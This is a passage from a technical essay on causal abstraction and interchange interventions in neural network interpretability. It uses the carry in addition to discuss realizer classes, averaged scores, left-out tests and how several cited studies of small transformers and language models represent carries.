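which is positive whenever a is more than 199 times b. The invariance condition therefore fails if the inputs can be any real numbers. Splitting "different" into "slightly different" and "very different" won't repair it, because the answer depends on the ratio between the two differences, so no single cut-off for a works for every b. What does work is limiting the inputs so that the largest difference is never more than 199 times the smallest one above zero. The original claim about the network is safe, since Geiger and colleagues allow only 0 and 1 as inputs to the high-level model.

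The map also fails for some activations that no input produces. Geiger and colleagues define it with a formula that assigns "same" whenever the two numbers in the activation are equal, so (5, 5) counts as a realizer of "same". No input produces (5, 5), because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive. If a researcher writes (5, 5) into the network, the next layer receives a sum of 10, just as it does for (10, 0). With b = 0, s is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, so the network outputs "no match", whereas (0, 0) gives "match".

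This doesn't count against the abstraction, because a footnote in the paper limits the relevant interventions to what actually happens in the network on its possible inputs. But it means a formula for a map is incomplete without a specified domain.

Researchers can leave the domain without noticing. If the base gives (5, 0) and the source gives (0, 5), swapping only the second unit creates (5, 5). Averaging (10, 0) and (0, 10) also creates (5, 5), which the formula classifies as "same" even though both original activations are realizers of "different". Methods that swap part of an activation or use an average for a whole category can therefore produce an activation that is not a realizer of anything. The effect of such an activation isn't evidence that the actual realizers have different effects.

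### What an average can hide

A single interchange accuracy can look good even when a value has two realizer classes with nothing in common. Suppose that 90% of inputs belong to class A and 10% to class B. Swaps always work when base and source come from the same class and never work when they come from different classes. If the researcher draws both at random, the expected accuracy is

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

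The variable works perfectly within each class, but you can't use results from one class to predict what happens when you move its realizers into the other. Many people would miss this and take the 82% score to mean that the variable is mostly right but a bit noisy. The more uneven the classes, the higher the average and the easier the problem is to miss. With classes of 99% and 1%, the score would be about 98%. If the division is instead between the 28 carrying pairs without a nine and the 17 with one, the same calculation gives only 53%, which would probably make someone look for the cause.

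Researchers should therefore report a table with a row for each source class and a column for each target class, meaning the class of the base that receives the activation. For the example above it would be:

| Source | Target: class A | Target: class B |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 100% (81% of random swaps) | 0% (9% of random swaps) |
| Class B | 0% (9% of random swaps) | 100% (1% of random swaps) |

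The bases should include inputs that don't carry, sorted by the same rule as the sources. The base 9+0, for instance, belongs with the pairs that contain a nine.

The pattern of failures can suggest what to look at next. If a whole row is low, the chosen coordinates may not hold the value for that source class. If a whole column is low, later layers may read the value from somewhere else when they process inputs of that class. High scores only on the diagonal suggest two separate codes. The table can also be asymmetric. If class A activations contain both codes and class B activations contain only one, swaps from A to B can work while swaps from B to A fail.

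Running the same number of swaps for each cell is better than drawing them all at random. Of 1,000 random swaps, only about 10 would have both base and source in class B. Even if all 10 worked, the true success rate could be as low as 74%, since at that rate ten successes in a row happen about one time in twenty. A hundred successes out of a hundred would raise this lower limit to about 97%, if the swaps use different inputs that aren't near-copies of one another.

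Variables with two values create another problem, because the simple model often predicts that a swap will change nothing. In one-digit addition, the base and source inputs have the same carry in 45² + 55² = 5,050 of the 10,000 combinations. A place that the later layers ignore would therefore score 50.5% if the network otherwise adds correctly. If only 10% of inputs had a carry of 1, an ignored place would score 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, the same as the two perfectly separate classes.

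One remedy is to score only the swaps that should change the answer, so that an ignored place gets 0%. This still leaves the problem of lucky guesses when there are only two possible answers. If swaps between classes A and B gave the right answer half the time, like coin tosses, the average in the earlier example would rise from 82% to 91%. A task with more possible answers reduces this problem, since a network is unlikely to produce 16 by accident. Otherwise, the researcher can work out a baseline for each cell of the table, as the score that an ignored place or a random guess would get there, and report

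(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

This score is 0 for a cell that does no better than its baseline and 1 for a cell with perfect accuracy. An accuracy of 82% becomes 0.64 if the baseline is 50%, and 0 if the baseline is 82%.

### When the condition fails

A single exception, such as 5+5, breaks the condition. Geiger and colleagues therefore define approximate abstraction, which measures how closely the two models agree. The researcher chooses a measure of similarity between outcomes, a probability for each intervention, and a way of combining the results into one number. If that number is above a cut-off the researcher has chosen, the high-level model counts as an approximate abstraction. Interchange accuracy is the special case in which a match scores 1, a mismatch scores 0, and the researcher averages the scores.

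These choices can determine whether a split shows up. The network with classes of 90% and 10% scores 82% with random swaps, 50% if each cell of the table gets equal weight, and 0% if only the worst cell is reported. Geiger and colleagues mention a stricter version, proposed by Beckers and colleagues, that uses the largest mismatch from any intervention. That seems too strict for most trained networks, because one odd activation would decide the result. Reporting the worst cell is a reasonable compromise, since it avoids this problem and still exposes a class that fails.

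An example in *Causal Abstraction* involves carrying. It compares the last digit of a sum with the sum of the last digits, which for 7+8 are 5 and 15. If all digits are equally likely, the average gap is 4.5, but the gap is 10 for the 45 pairs of digits that carry and 0 for the other 55. Anyone who knew only the average might think the simple model was always moderately wrong.

Geiger and colleagues also note that, for safety reasons, people may need a perfectly faithful explanation for some kinds of input but only a less exact one for others. Approximate abstraction allows this because the researcher can give the important inputs most or all of the weight. But the researcher should choose the weights before seeing the results; otherwise the weights become another way to hide failures.

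Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, instead give a high-level value a well-defined effect even when its realizers behave differently. In their example, two of three insurance plans are cheap, but a claim has a 0.9 chance of approval under one cheap plan and a 0.1 chance under the other. A cheap plan therefore has no single effect on approval, so they propose treating "cheap" as a probability distribution over the two plans. Setting the high-level variable to "cheap" then means drawing a plan at random from that distribution, and the lost detail about which plan was drawn becomes part of the model's background noise.

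The answer depends on how common each plan is. In the example, 80% of the cheap plans sold by the more reputable company are the good one, compared with 20% at the other company. If we use each company's own mix, a cheap plan leads to approval with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

at the reputable company and, by the same calculation, 0.26 at the other. The company matters here even though the variable is fixed at "cheap", and even though, in the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. A similar result in a network would be a useful warning sign. If the carry is fixed at 1 but the source digits still affect whether the answer begins with 1, the realizers of "carry = 1" may be mixed, or the swap may have moved something besides the carry.

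Xia and Bareinboim developed this method mainly for cases where nobody can check the invariance condition because the true low-level model is unknown, or where the data must be compressed so heavily that the condition is bound to fail. They used the method successfully on images. Researchers studying a network need it less, because they have all the weights and can test each realizer class directly. It is still a legitimate way to predict how often something will happen when the mix of realizers stays the same.

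Averaging over realizers doesn't turn a mixed category into a kind. Suppose that the carry from the 28 digit pairs without a nine always produces a leading 1 when pasted into a new sum, and the carry from the other 17 never does. If all 45 pairs were sampled equally, "carry = 1" would produce a leading 1 about 62% of the time. That figure is correct for this mix, but it would be badly wrong for a list of prices like 4.99, where almost every carry in the last column involves a nine.

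## Testing unseen realizers and revising the variable

A researcher with a separate success rate for each class can correct an average when the mix of classes changes, as it does for prices, but nobody can correct for a class that the tests never included. Kim's imagined records of green jade had this gap, because every sample was jadeite. With a network, a researcher can check the records for such a gap before announcing a result, and can also create one on purpose by keeping one class out of the evidence and then testing on it.

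### Leaving out a class

For the carry, the test could work like this:

1. Sort the inputs into classes, and record which class every base and source came from.
2. Choose a class to leave out, such as the pairs with a nine.
3. Fit the map using only the other inputs.
4. Swap activations from the left-out class into familiar bases, and familiar activations into bases from the left-out class.
5. Start again with a different class left out.

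An ordinary test set can't replace this procedure. If all the records are of jadeite, then so is any random tenth of them.

In one-digit addition, 81 of the 100 pairs contain no nine, which gives 6,561 combinations of base and source for fitting the map. Of these 81 pairs, 28 carry and 53 don't. The other 19 pairs contain a nine, and all carry except 9+0 and 0+9. A map that assigned "carry = 1" to anything unfamiliar would therefore be right about 17 of the 19. To catch this, the researcher should look separately at the 901 swaps that should add a leading 1 (17 sources and 53 bases) and the 56 that should remove one (2 sources and 28 bases).

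If the map fails on the left-out class, the researcher can fit one new map to that class alone and another to a mixture of all the classes, then test both on fresh swaps. If the single-class map works within its class but the mixed map can't handle swaps between classes, the network probably has a separate code for that class. If the mixed map does handle swaps between classes, the original map was too narrow, and its failure is weaker evidence against the variable than it first seemed. If neither map works, the variable may be somewhere else in the network, or the network may not have it for those inputs. The next test needs a different class, because the left-out class has now been used for fitting.

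Thousands of successful swaps can give false confidence if they come from only a few classes. Suppose the map passes on all five classes tested. If those classes were drawn at random from a larger collection, and the map would pass on only 55% of that collection, it would still pass five in a row about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Researchers also test the classes they thought of rather than a random sample, and those classes are probably easier than the rest.

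### Classes that the sample misses

The researcher may not know that a class exists. If it makes up a share p of the inputs, the probability that n random inputs all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For a class with a 1% share and a sample of 60, this is 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55, so the sample is more likely than not to contain no member of the class. A 95% chance of including at least one member requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

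which means 299 inputs. For a class with a 0.1% share, it takes almost 3,000. Even then, one member isn't much of a test. For a 95% chance of at least ten members of the 1% class, the researcher needs almost 1,600 random inputs. It is much cheaper to write ten such inputs deliberately, but that only works for classes somebody has noticed.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a rough estimate of the share of future inputs that will belong to classes absent from the sample. It is the number of classes that appear exactly once, divided by the sample size. If a researcher clusters 299 activations and finds six clusters with one member each, about 2% of new inputs should fall outside every cluster found. The estimate holds only if the new inputs come from the same source as the old ones.

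### Predicting which answers will be right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether a variable located on familiar inputs helps predict when a model will answer unfamiliar ones correctly. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks: judging whether a price lies between two others, completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions, and following an instruction. For each task, they chose two changes to the inputs that made the model less accurate, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign or putting the names in another language. Rephrasing the sentences about names lowered its accuracy from 98% to 71%.

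Their best method, counterfactual simulation, takes the variable from the new input, pastes it into several familiar inputs that the model answers correctly, and counts how often the output is what the high-level model predicts. A high count means that the model will probably answer the new input correctly. Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's confidence in its answer, and with a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activation at the prompt's last token. The scores below give the probability that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. For confidence, the table gives the best of four versions.

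| Inputs | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, ordinary | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Prices, different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names, ordinary | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Names in another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Multiple choice, ordinary | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

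Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings. The prices are the most instructive case, because a comparison on ordinary prices alone would have favored the probe. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, confidence did slightly better. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the questions range from international law to abstract algebra and share little except their format, so the high-level model is very incomplete.

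These results support projection, but less directly than they might seem to. The method predicts whether an answer will be right, but not what a wrong answer will be. It also has to run each new input and test its activation, which is more like examining every new stone than predicting the colour of nephrite from that of jadeite. The finding that carries over to new inputs is that the model tends to get an input right when its activation works in familiar bases.

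A second method, value probing, doesn't use swaps. It fits a classifier to the familiar realizers and measures how confidently the classifier assigns a new activation to one of the variable's values. Confidence should be low for an activation that lies between the known groups or far outside them. Value probing usually did worse than the swap-based method, scoring only 0.611 on names in another language. This is consistent with the earlier point that an activation's location is a poor guide to what it does.

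Huang and colleagues also found that variables with higher interchange accuracy generally gave better predictions, except when interchange accuracy was close to 1. Some representations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted poorly. They think the model computes these representations easily whether or not it answers correctly. When two places in a network have similar interchange accuracy, they would prefer the one that predicts better, which seems sensible.

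### What a general claim has to specify

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) want researchers to say exactly what they are claiming before anyone asks whether it generalizes. A claim should specify its estimand, the quantity that would answer the question, such as the share of swaps from pairs with a nine that produce a leading 1. It should specify the intervention class, the changes to the network that it covers, such as swapping eight coordinates at the equals sign. It should also specify the equivalence class, all the hypotheses that the evidence can't distinguish. In one-digit addition, "the digits carry" and "the answer has two digits" are true of the same pairs, so no swap among those inputs can show which of them the network represents. Swaps among longer sums can, because 17+18 carries in the last column without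 adding a digit to the answer.

Joshi and colleagues also annotated 186 claims from 50 papers, and judged that readers could take about half of them to assert more than the method had shown. One common pattern was generalizing beyond the one set of prompts tested. They blame unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings. The figure is rough because the study was a pilot and depended on assigning fixed meanings to verbs such as "encodes".

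To decide when a result carries over to a new setting, they recommend the theory of transportability from causal inference. In the simplest case this amounts to a weighted average. If sₖ is the success rate in class k and qₖ is that class's share of the new inputs, then

expected success = q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + … + qₙsₙ.

Suppose that swaps succeed 99% of the time in class A and 40% in class B. The overall success rate is about 93% in a test where 90% of inputs belong to A and the rest to B, but about 58% in a new setting where only 30% belong to A. If 20% of the new inputs instead belong to an untested class, and A and B keep their proportions in the rest, we can only say that the overall rate lies between 46% and 66%.

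The calculation's reliability depends on the list of classes. A researcher who doesn't know that the network treats nines differently will not mention nines when stating the conditions of the claim. Joshi and colleagues' requirements make a claim easier to check, but the researcher still has to look for classes where it might fail.

### Implementation and explanation

In the paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that a network implements a simple model if any map at all makes the two agree, even though the triviality theorem then implies that almost every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Their reason is that such a map already gives researchers complete control. For each change to a high-level variable, some operation on the network has the matching result, and researchers can change one variable while leaving the others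 alone.

Geiger and colleagues think an explanation must also help predict the network's behaviour, including after further training and on tasks whose limits nobody can state exactly. They expect an explanation to do this only if the map picks out parts that are "native to how the system works". They add that networks tend to learn in ways that favour compact descriptions, which gives some reason to expect simple algorithms to predict well.

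The best objection is that successful prediction is only a symptom of the difference between a good map and a gerrymandered one. Suppose that a rotation and a gerrymandered map both match all 10,000 swaps in one-digit addition, but only the rotation works on "seven plus eight". The network didn't change between the two tests. Whatever made the rotation succeed was already a fact about how the network handled digits, so it seems to belong in an account of what the network implements. Geiger and colleagues' view also implies that if we cared only about the 100 sums, the gerrymandered map would explain the answers as well as the rotation does. They more or less accept this, since they find it hard to imagine what more we could demand for a single, precisely bounded behaviour. But the gerrymandered map may be computing the carry itself, so it is hard to believe that it explains how the network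 adds.

They could reply that nobody has described the extra fact in general terms without relying on a notion like naturalness, and that the right restriction on maps may differ between brains and networks or between tasks. Still, the objection seems right that there is such a fact. In the small same-or-different network, the fact is that the weights leading out of the two units are equal. In a language model we usually can't state it, so success on left-out classes is the best evidence we have. A closed list of inputs leaves nothing to predict, so a perfect score on it shouldn't be enough to call the variable a kind.

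### What to do after a failure

When a variable fails on some realizers, the researcher can keep it as an approximation, restrict it to some inputs, split it by class or drop it.

Keeping the variable makes sense when the failures are few and don't matter much for the intended use. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that fits a simple model except for one mistake, and a patched model that copies the mistake. Strictly speaking, the network implements only the patched model. But the simple model may explain more, partly because simpler models tend to predict better and partly because it lets us say that the network made a mistake. If 5+5 is the only exception, we should still use "carry" and note the exception. The patch is worth taking seriously only if it predicts something else, for example that the network also fails on "five plus five".

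If the failures cover a whole class of inputs, treating the variable as an approximation would mislead anyone who works with that class. The researcher can instead restrict the variable, say to sums written in digits, as long as people can tell from an input alone whether the claim covers it. A restriction to "sums on which the swaps succeed" doesn't qualify, because people would have to run the swaps to find out which sums it covers. The restricted claim then needs new tests within its range, because the old results were used to choose the restriction.

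Splitting the variable is better than restricting it if the failing class has a working code of its own. The researcher replaces "carry" with two variables, each with its own map, and does not generalize from one to the other without a separate test.

Dropping the variable is right when its predictions are no better than the baseline in any class, when the same search does equally well in an untrained network, or when another variable accounts for the successes. The last of these happened in the logic puzzle that Li and colleagues studied, where the map for the answer actually picked out the third condition, and splitting could not have fixed that.

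These verdicts apply to one effect at a time, so a researcher may have to split a variable for one effect and keep it whole for another.

### Models that each cover some of the inputs

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, developed a systematic way to split. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. At each of its 12 layers, they looked for variables including the separate numbers X, Y and Z, the partial sums X+Y, Y+Z and X+Z, and the total. Up to layer 4, they could locate the three separate numbers. At layer 11, they could locate only the total. In the layers between, every variable except the total was only partly accurate. X+Y was more accurate than the other partial sums, probably because the model processes its input from left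 to right and can use X when it processes Y.

Pîslar and colleagues suggest that a middle layer may hold different things for different inputs. Their combined model assigns each input to one of several simple models, so that it might use X+Y for some sums and Z for others. Any inputs left over go to a trivial model that contains only the total and makes no claim about the steps before it. The coverage of the combined model, which they call its strength, is

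1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model / all inputs).

To assign the inputs, they first test every pair in both directions under each simple model. They then choose a target accuracy and, for each model, build the largest group they can find in which swaps between inputs reach that accuracy. They keep the largest of these groups, remove its inputs and repeat with the rest. The procedure is greedy because it takes the best option at each step without checking whether another order would cover more inputs.

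There is a trade-off between coverage and accuracy. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect accuracy but explains nothing, and assigning them all to X+Y is a strong claim that is often wrong. In layer 7 of the addition network, combinations of models covered more inputs than single models did when the required accuracy was between 90% and 100%, but this advantage disappeared at 80%.

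The second task was to work out the truth value of expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. In layer 10, no single model covered more than half of the inputs at perfect accuracy. Two combinations of models covered 75%, and another covered 88%. At 80% accuracy, every model covered all 64 inputs.

This resembles Kim's local reduction, which gives a separate account of pain for each type of creature. In the form of Kim's restricted laws, a split of the carry might include

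the pair contains a nine → (carry = 1 ↔ the activation is in region B).

But the two cases differ in two important ways. Kim keeps the mental state the same and lets its physical realizer vary, whereas Pîslar and colleagues let the high-level variable vary as well. At layer 7, some inputs may have no X+Y to realize. The types are also chosen differently. Biologists could tell humans from reptiles long before anyone compared their pains, so a finding about some humans applies to other humans. Pîslar and colleagues group inputs because the same account works for them. The result is a list of inputs, and we can't use it to decide which group 11+4+2 belongs in.

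### Splitting too far

If a researcher forms the groups and scores them on the same inputs, as Pîslar and colleagues did, a high score can be almost automatic. In the extreme case, every input gets its own group, and each swap puts an activation back into the input it came from. That changes nothing, so the score is 100% for any map in any network that answers correctly.

Pîslar and colleagues avoid this extreme by allowing only one group for each simple model, but in their truth-value task, a place in the network that later layers ignore could still score well. Swaps there never change the answer, and the simple model for X also predicts no change whenever two inputs have the same value of X. X is true in half of the 64 inputs, so those 32 form a group with perfect accuracy. A second variable that varies independently of X is true in half of the remaining 32, which adds 16. An ignored place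 could thus reach 50% coverage with one variable and 75% with two, the same levels that Pîslar and colleagues report for single models and for some of their combinations. It would also score 75% over all swaps of X, not far below the 80% at which every model covered everything. The combination that reached 88% exceeds what this calculation allows, and the addition task is much less exposed to this problem because only a tenth of its inputs have any given value of X. Still, running the same procedure on an untrained network would show how much of the coverage reflects something the network has learned.

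Splitting can also fit accidents in the results. Suppose swaps fail for 15 of the 45 carrying activations for no systematic reason. Dividing the 45 by whether their swaps work describes the results perfectly, but it takes 45 yes-or-no labels, as many as listing the results themselves. The only way to find out which group a carrying pair in a new format belongs to is to run the swap that the division was meant to predict. "Contains a nine" is a far better division if it fits, because it is short and anyone can apply it to an untested input.

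Even simple rules can fit by luck if a researcher tries enough of them. If 20 irrelevant ways of dividing the inputs each have a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The researcher should write down the rule for a split, then collect new inputs and check whether the split variable predicts the new swaps better than the unsplit one did. If each new batch of inputs requires another class, the researcher should stop splitting and drop the variable.

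## Worked case: the carry in addition

So far the carry has come from a single pair of digits, which had to total at least 10. In a longer sum, a column whose digits total 9 also carries if it receives a carry from the column on its right. Researchers can therefore split the realizers using arithmetic rather than their test results, and can apply the same split to any untested sum.

### Generated and propagated carries

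In both 147+293 and 147+255, the hundreds column receives a carry of 1. In the first sum the tens digits total 13, so the tens column generates the carry whatever happens in the units. In the second the tens digits total 9, and the column carries only because 7+5 does. It propagates a carry that began further to the right. If t is the total of a column's two digits, the rule is

carry out = 1 if t ≥ 10, or if t = 9 and carry in = 1; otherwise 0.

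Of the 100 digit pairs, 45 generate a carry, 10 (0+9, 1+8 and so on up to 9+0) pass on any carry they receive, and 45 never carry. With random digits, the probability p that a column carries soon settles at 0.5, the solution of p = 0.45 + 0.1p. Propagated carries account for 0.05 of that 0.5, or one carry in ten, so an average score can easily hide poor performance on them.

Long runs are much rarer, because k neighbouring columns all total 9 with probability 10⁻ᵏ. A carry from the units crosses the next four columns in only 45 in a million random sums. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) studies networks that add 32-digit numbers, and its standard test has 10,000 random sums. The expected number of these sums with a run of six or more columns totalling 9 is only about 0.24, so the test probably contains none. The study therefore includes 500 extra sums for each minimum run length.

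The swaps follow the same division. The base is 231+124, which has no carries and comes to 355. Pasting in the hundreds column's incoming carry from either 147+293 or 147+255 should change the answer to 455. A third source, 256+142, has tens digits that total 9 but receive no carry, so pasting from it should leave the answer at 355. Without this third source, a network that treated every tens total of 9 as a carry would pass.

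### Small networks trained to add

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers. The training data included 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, so the model couldn't have memorized them all. It writes its answer from left to right, so it must compute each carry before it writes the answer digits for the columns that produce the carry.

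The network has three attention heads, the parts that move information between positions. For a digit in the middle of the answer, they seem to divide the work like this:

- One head adds the column's own two digits and keeps only the last digit of the total.
- Another works out whether the next column to the right totals less than 9, exactly 9, or at least 10.
- The last works out whether the column after that totals at least 10.

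When Quirke and Barez replaced the first of these heads' output with its average, the error on sums without carries rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Averaging the output of either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. They think a later stage has memorized the right digit for each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, but they haven't tested this.

The network can therefore use information from only two columns to the right. It handles 45+55 but not 445+555, where the carry has to cross two columns. An example in the group's later paper conflicts slightly with this account. It gives the network's answer to 555+446 as 0901, where the hundreds digit is wrong even though the carry crosses only one column to reach it. We can test the two descriptions by comparing the error rates they predict. A network that failed whenever a carry had to cross one column would get about 17% of random five-digit sums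 wrong, while one that failed only when a carry had to cross two or more would get 3 × 0.45 × 0.01 = 1.35% wrong. A one-layer network trained to reproduce the original results made 12,621 mistakes in a million sums, or 1.26%. If those sums were random, the two-column account is right.

For this network, the variable should be restricted to sums in which no two neighbouring columns each total 9, a condition anyone can check from the sum itself. It is less clear whether "carry = 1" is a single kind within that range. Three of the six combinations of the two carry-related heads indicate an incoming carry. If the later stage is a lookup table, training had to fill in the entries for each combination separately. "Carry = 1" would then be a true summary of separate entries, as Fodor allows, but success with generated carries would be weak evidence about propagated ones. Quirke and Barez disabled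 heads rather than swapping carries between sums, so their results don't settle the question.

The later paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), covers 46 small networks, nearly all with two or three layers, for numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Hard cases, such as long runs of nines, made up 60% of the training data, and 29 of the networks made fewer than ten mistakes in a million sums. In the proposed algorithm, each column gets the value 1 if it generates a carry, 0 if it can't carry, and U (uncertain) if it totals 9. The network then replaces each U with the value of the next column to the right. For 555+448, the values are U, U and 1, so both Us become 1 and the carry into the thousands is 1.

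Quirke and colleagues tested the final, resolved carry with swaps in four of the networks. Swaps that changed only the carry at the right-hand end of a run of nines changed exactly the answer digit that depended on that carry, while control swaps that kept the same carry left that digit unchanged. The stage that adds the carry to the column's digits also works like a switch. As they gradually moved its input from "no carry" to "carry", its output jumped from one digit to the next.

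This is good evidence that a carry variable exists and that propagated carries have the effect they should. Generated and propagated carries feed the same switch, so I expect them to be interchangeable and would keep the variable. A table of swaps in both directions between the two classes would confirm this most directly.

The evidence that the whole family uses this algorithm is weaker. An automated search found every required step in all 27 accurate networks that can add, but it looked only for parts that fit the algorithm, so it couldn't have found a rival one. A test on one five-digit network provides some further support. Keeping only 48 of its 152 parts preserved 94% of its accuracy (62% with a harsher disruption of the rest), whereas keeping random sets of 48 preserved none. Different networks use different heads for the same steps, so the carry is multiply realized across the family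 even if it's uniform within each network.

Some of the networks also subtract, which raises the question of whether a carry and a borrow are one kind. In one six-digit network, the same final stage uses both, but the directions that hold them are nearly perpendicular (cosine about 0.21). Subtractions with positive and negative answers, by contrast, use nearly the same direction (cosine 0.9). Carry and borrow therefore need separate maps, at least in that network.

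Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found a similar arrangement in other two-layer networks. The first layer mostly adds digits, and the second determines which positions need a carried one and then adds it.

For one type of small network, we can show without running any swaps that generated and propagated carries have the same effects. *PLOT* (2026) uses a recurrent network that adds two four-digit binary numbers one column at a time, from right to left. It passes only a list of 16 numbers from one column to the next, and it gets all 256 possible sums right. Suppose we replace that list partway through one sum (the base) with the list from the same point in another (the source). From then on, the network does what it would do for a third sum, whose right-hand columns come from the source and whose left-hand columns come from the base. That third sum is also one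 of the 256, so the remaining digits must be correct whether the source's carry was generated or propagated.

Carry propagation is also common in binary addition, because half of all digit pairs (0+1 and 1+0) pass an incoming carry along. The variable is worth keeping in this case. But the 256 sums are a fixed set, so the next test is to give the same network longer numbers.

### Looking one column ahead

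Language models learn addition from text rather than from millions of selected sums. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue that these models look only one column ahead when they write an answer from left to right. If the digits in that column add up to 9, looking one column ahead isn't enough to determine whether a carry is coming.

They tested this with sets of 100 three-digit sums. The table shows how often two language models got the first digit of the answer right.

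| Tens column | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals less than 9, no carry anywhere | 231+124 | 100% | 100% |
| Generates a carry | 252+163 | 100% | 99% |
| Propagates a carry | 246+155 | 77% | 81% |
| Totals 9 but receives no carry | 256+142 | 71% | 86% |

The difficulty is clearly where they predicted it, but the models do better than chance. A model with no information about the units column would predict a carry equally often in the last two rows, so its two scores would add up to about 100%. Mistral's add up to 148% and Gemma's to 167%, so both must be getting some information from two columns away.

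Baeumel and colleagues also calculate that their rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to what they measured. But they treat the 19 possible column totals as equally likely, when 9 is the most common total, produced by 10 of the 100 digit pairs. Weighting the totals by how often they occur gives about 95%. Mistral scored 94.6% without a worked example in the prompt, and Gemma 97.1%.

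A third model, Llama-3-8B, got almost every sum in these sets right, but it writes three digits at once. On six-digit numbers, which it writes in two chunks, its accuracy at the boundary between the chunks dropped sharply if the carry came from two columns away.

These results suggest splitting "carry = 1" in Mistral and Gemma into two cases: carries produced when the next column totals at least 10, and propagated carries. The models handle the first almost perfectly, while the second needs its own tests. The split is provisional because wrong answers show that the models sometimes fail to use a carry, but don't show what the models represent when they succeed.

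*The Shape of Addition* (2026) offers an account that would keep the carry whole. It proposes that language models represent a continuous "carry potential", which they then round down to get the carry. In effect, the potential for a column is

Φ = t₁/10 + t₂/100 + t₃/1000 + …,

where t₁ is the total of the next column to the right, t₂ the total of the one after that, and so on. For the hundreds column, Φ is 1.40 in 147+293 and 1.02 in 147+255, so both give a carry of 1. In 256+142 it is 0.98, which gives 0. If the network's version of Φ is a little noisy, it will make most of its mistakes near 1. After a run of k nines, Φ is always within 10⁻ᵏ of 1, so each extra column requires ten times the precision.

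On this account, generated and propagated carries lie on one scale and have the same effect once they pass the threshold. Propagated carries are harder only because they are always close to it. The two accounts differ on 153+251, where the tens digits total exactly 10 and Φ is 1.04. This sum should be easy for a model that looks one column ahead, but about as hard as 147+255 for a model with a noisy potential. A fifth of the digit pairs that generate a carry total exactly 10, so if Mistral used a noisy potential, it should have missed a few of the 100 sums with generated carries. It missed none, which slightly favours the one-column account for that model. A set of sums whose tens digits all total exactly 10 would be a much better test.

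### Adding without a carry

A network could also get sums right without representing a carry. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with many narrow rules of thumb, each handled by particular neurons. For instance, one neuron responds to results between 4 and 6 and makes the answer "5" more likely. Enough overlapping rules like this can pick out the right answer.

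Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), found a more systematic method in three language models. The models represent each number as a point on a kind of helix, described by nine values. One value grows with the number, and the other eight give its position on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle that repeats every 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees. Adding 7 and 8 means turning 252 degrees and then 288, for a total of 540. That is a full circle plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. The last digit is correct, but this circle doesn't record that the total went past 10. The sum's overall size comes from the other parts of the helix.

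Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found parallel paths in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for the rough size of a sum and another for its last digit. Suppose that for 47+38 one path gives "about 83" and the other gives "ends in 5". The nearest number that ends in 5 is 85, so the model has the right answer without working out whether 7+8 carries. This works whenever the rough estimate is less than 5 away from the correct sum.

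A network like this is easy to mistake for one with a carry, because its activations contain information about both numbers and a probe may well predict the carry from them. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) used probes to trace the stages of addition in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but it warns that the probes don't show that the model uses the information they detect or follows a carrying procedure.

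Researchers can use swaps to tell the two cases apart. If the carry has mixed realizers, swaps should work within each class, even if they fail between classes. If there is no carry, swaps should also fail within every class, wherever the researcher tries them. The network's mistakes can help too. A network that adds its columns correctly but gets the carry wrong might answer 75 for 47+38, but it shouldn't answer 95, because the only carry error it can make here is to drop the 1. A network that combines a rough estimate of the sum with a last digit could miss by 10 in either direction.

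We should drop the carry variable for a network that adds like this, even if it gets every answer right. However, the evidence doesn't show that all language models add this way. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds, and changed one digit of an answer by intervening on one group. Separate groups still need some way to account for a carry from the next column, but they might use a rule of thumb about that column rather than a carry variable.

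### The carry in a benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested for the variable directly. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares interpretability methods on the same models, tasks and swaps. One track scores methods for finding the parts of a network that matter for a task, and the other scores methods for locating variables. In the second track, entrants submit a place in the network, a reversible map and the coordinates that hold the variable, and the benchmark measures interchange accuracy. A private test set keeps entrants from tuning their methods to the answers.

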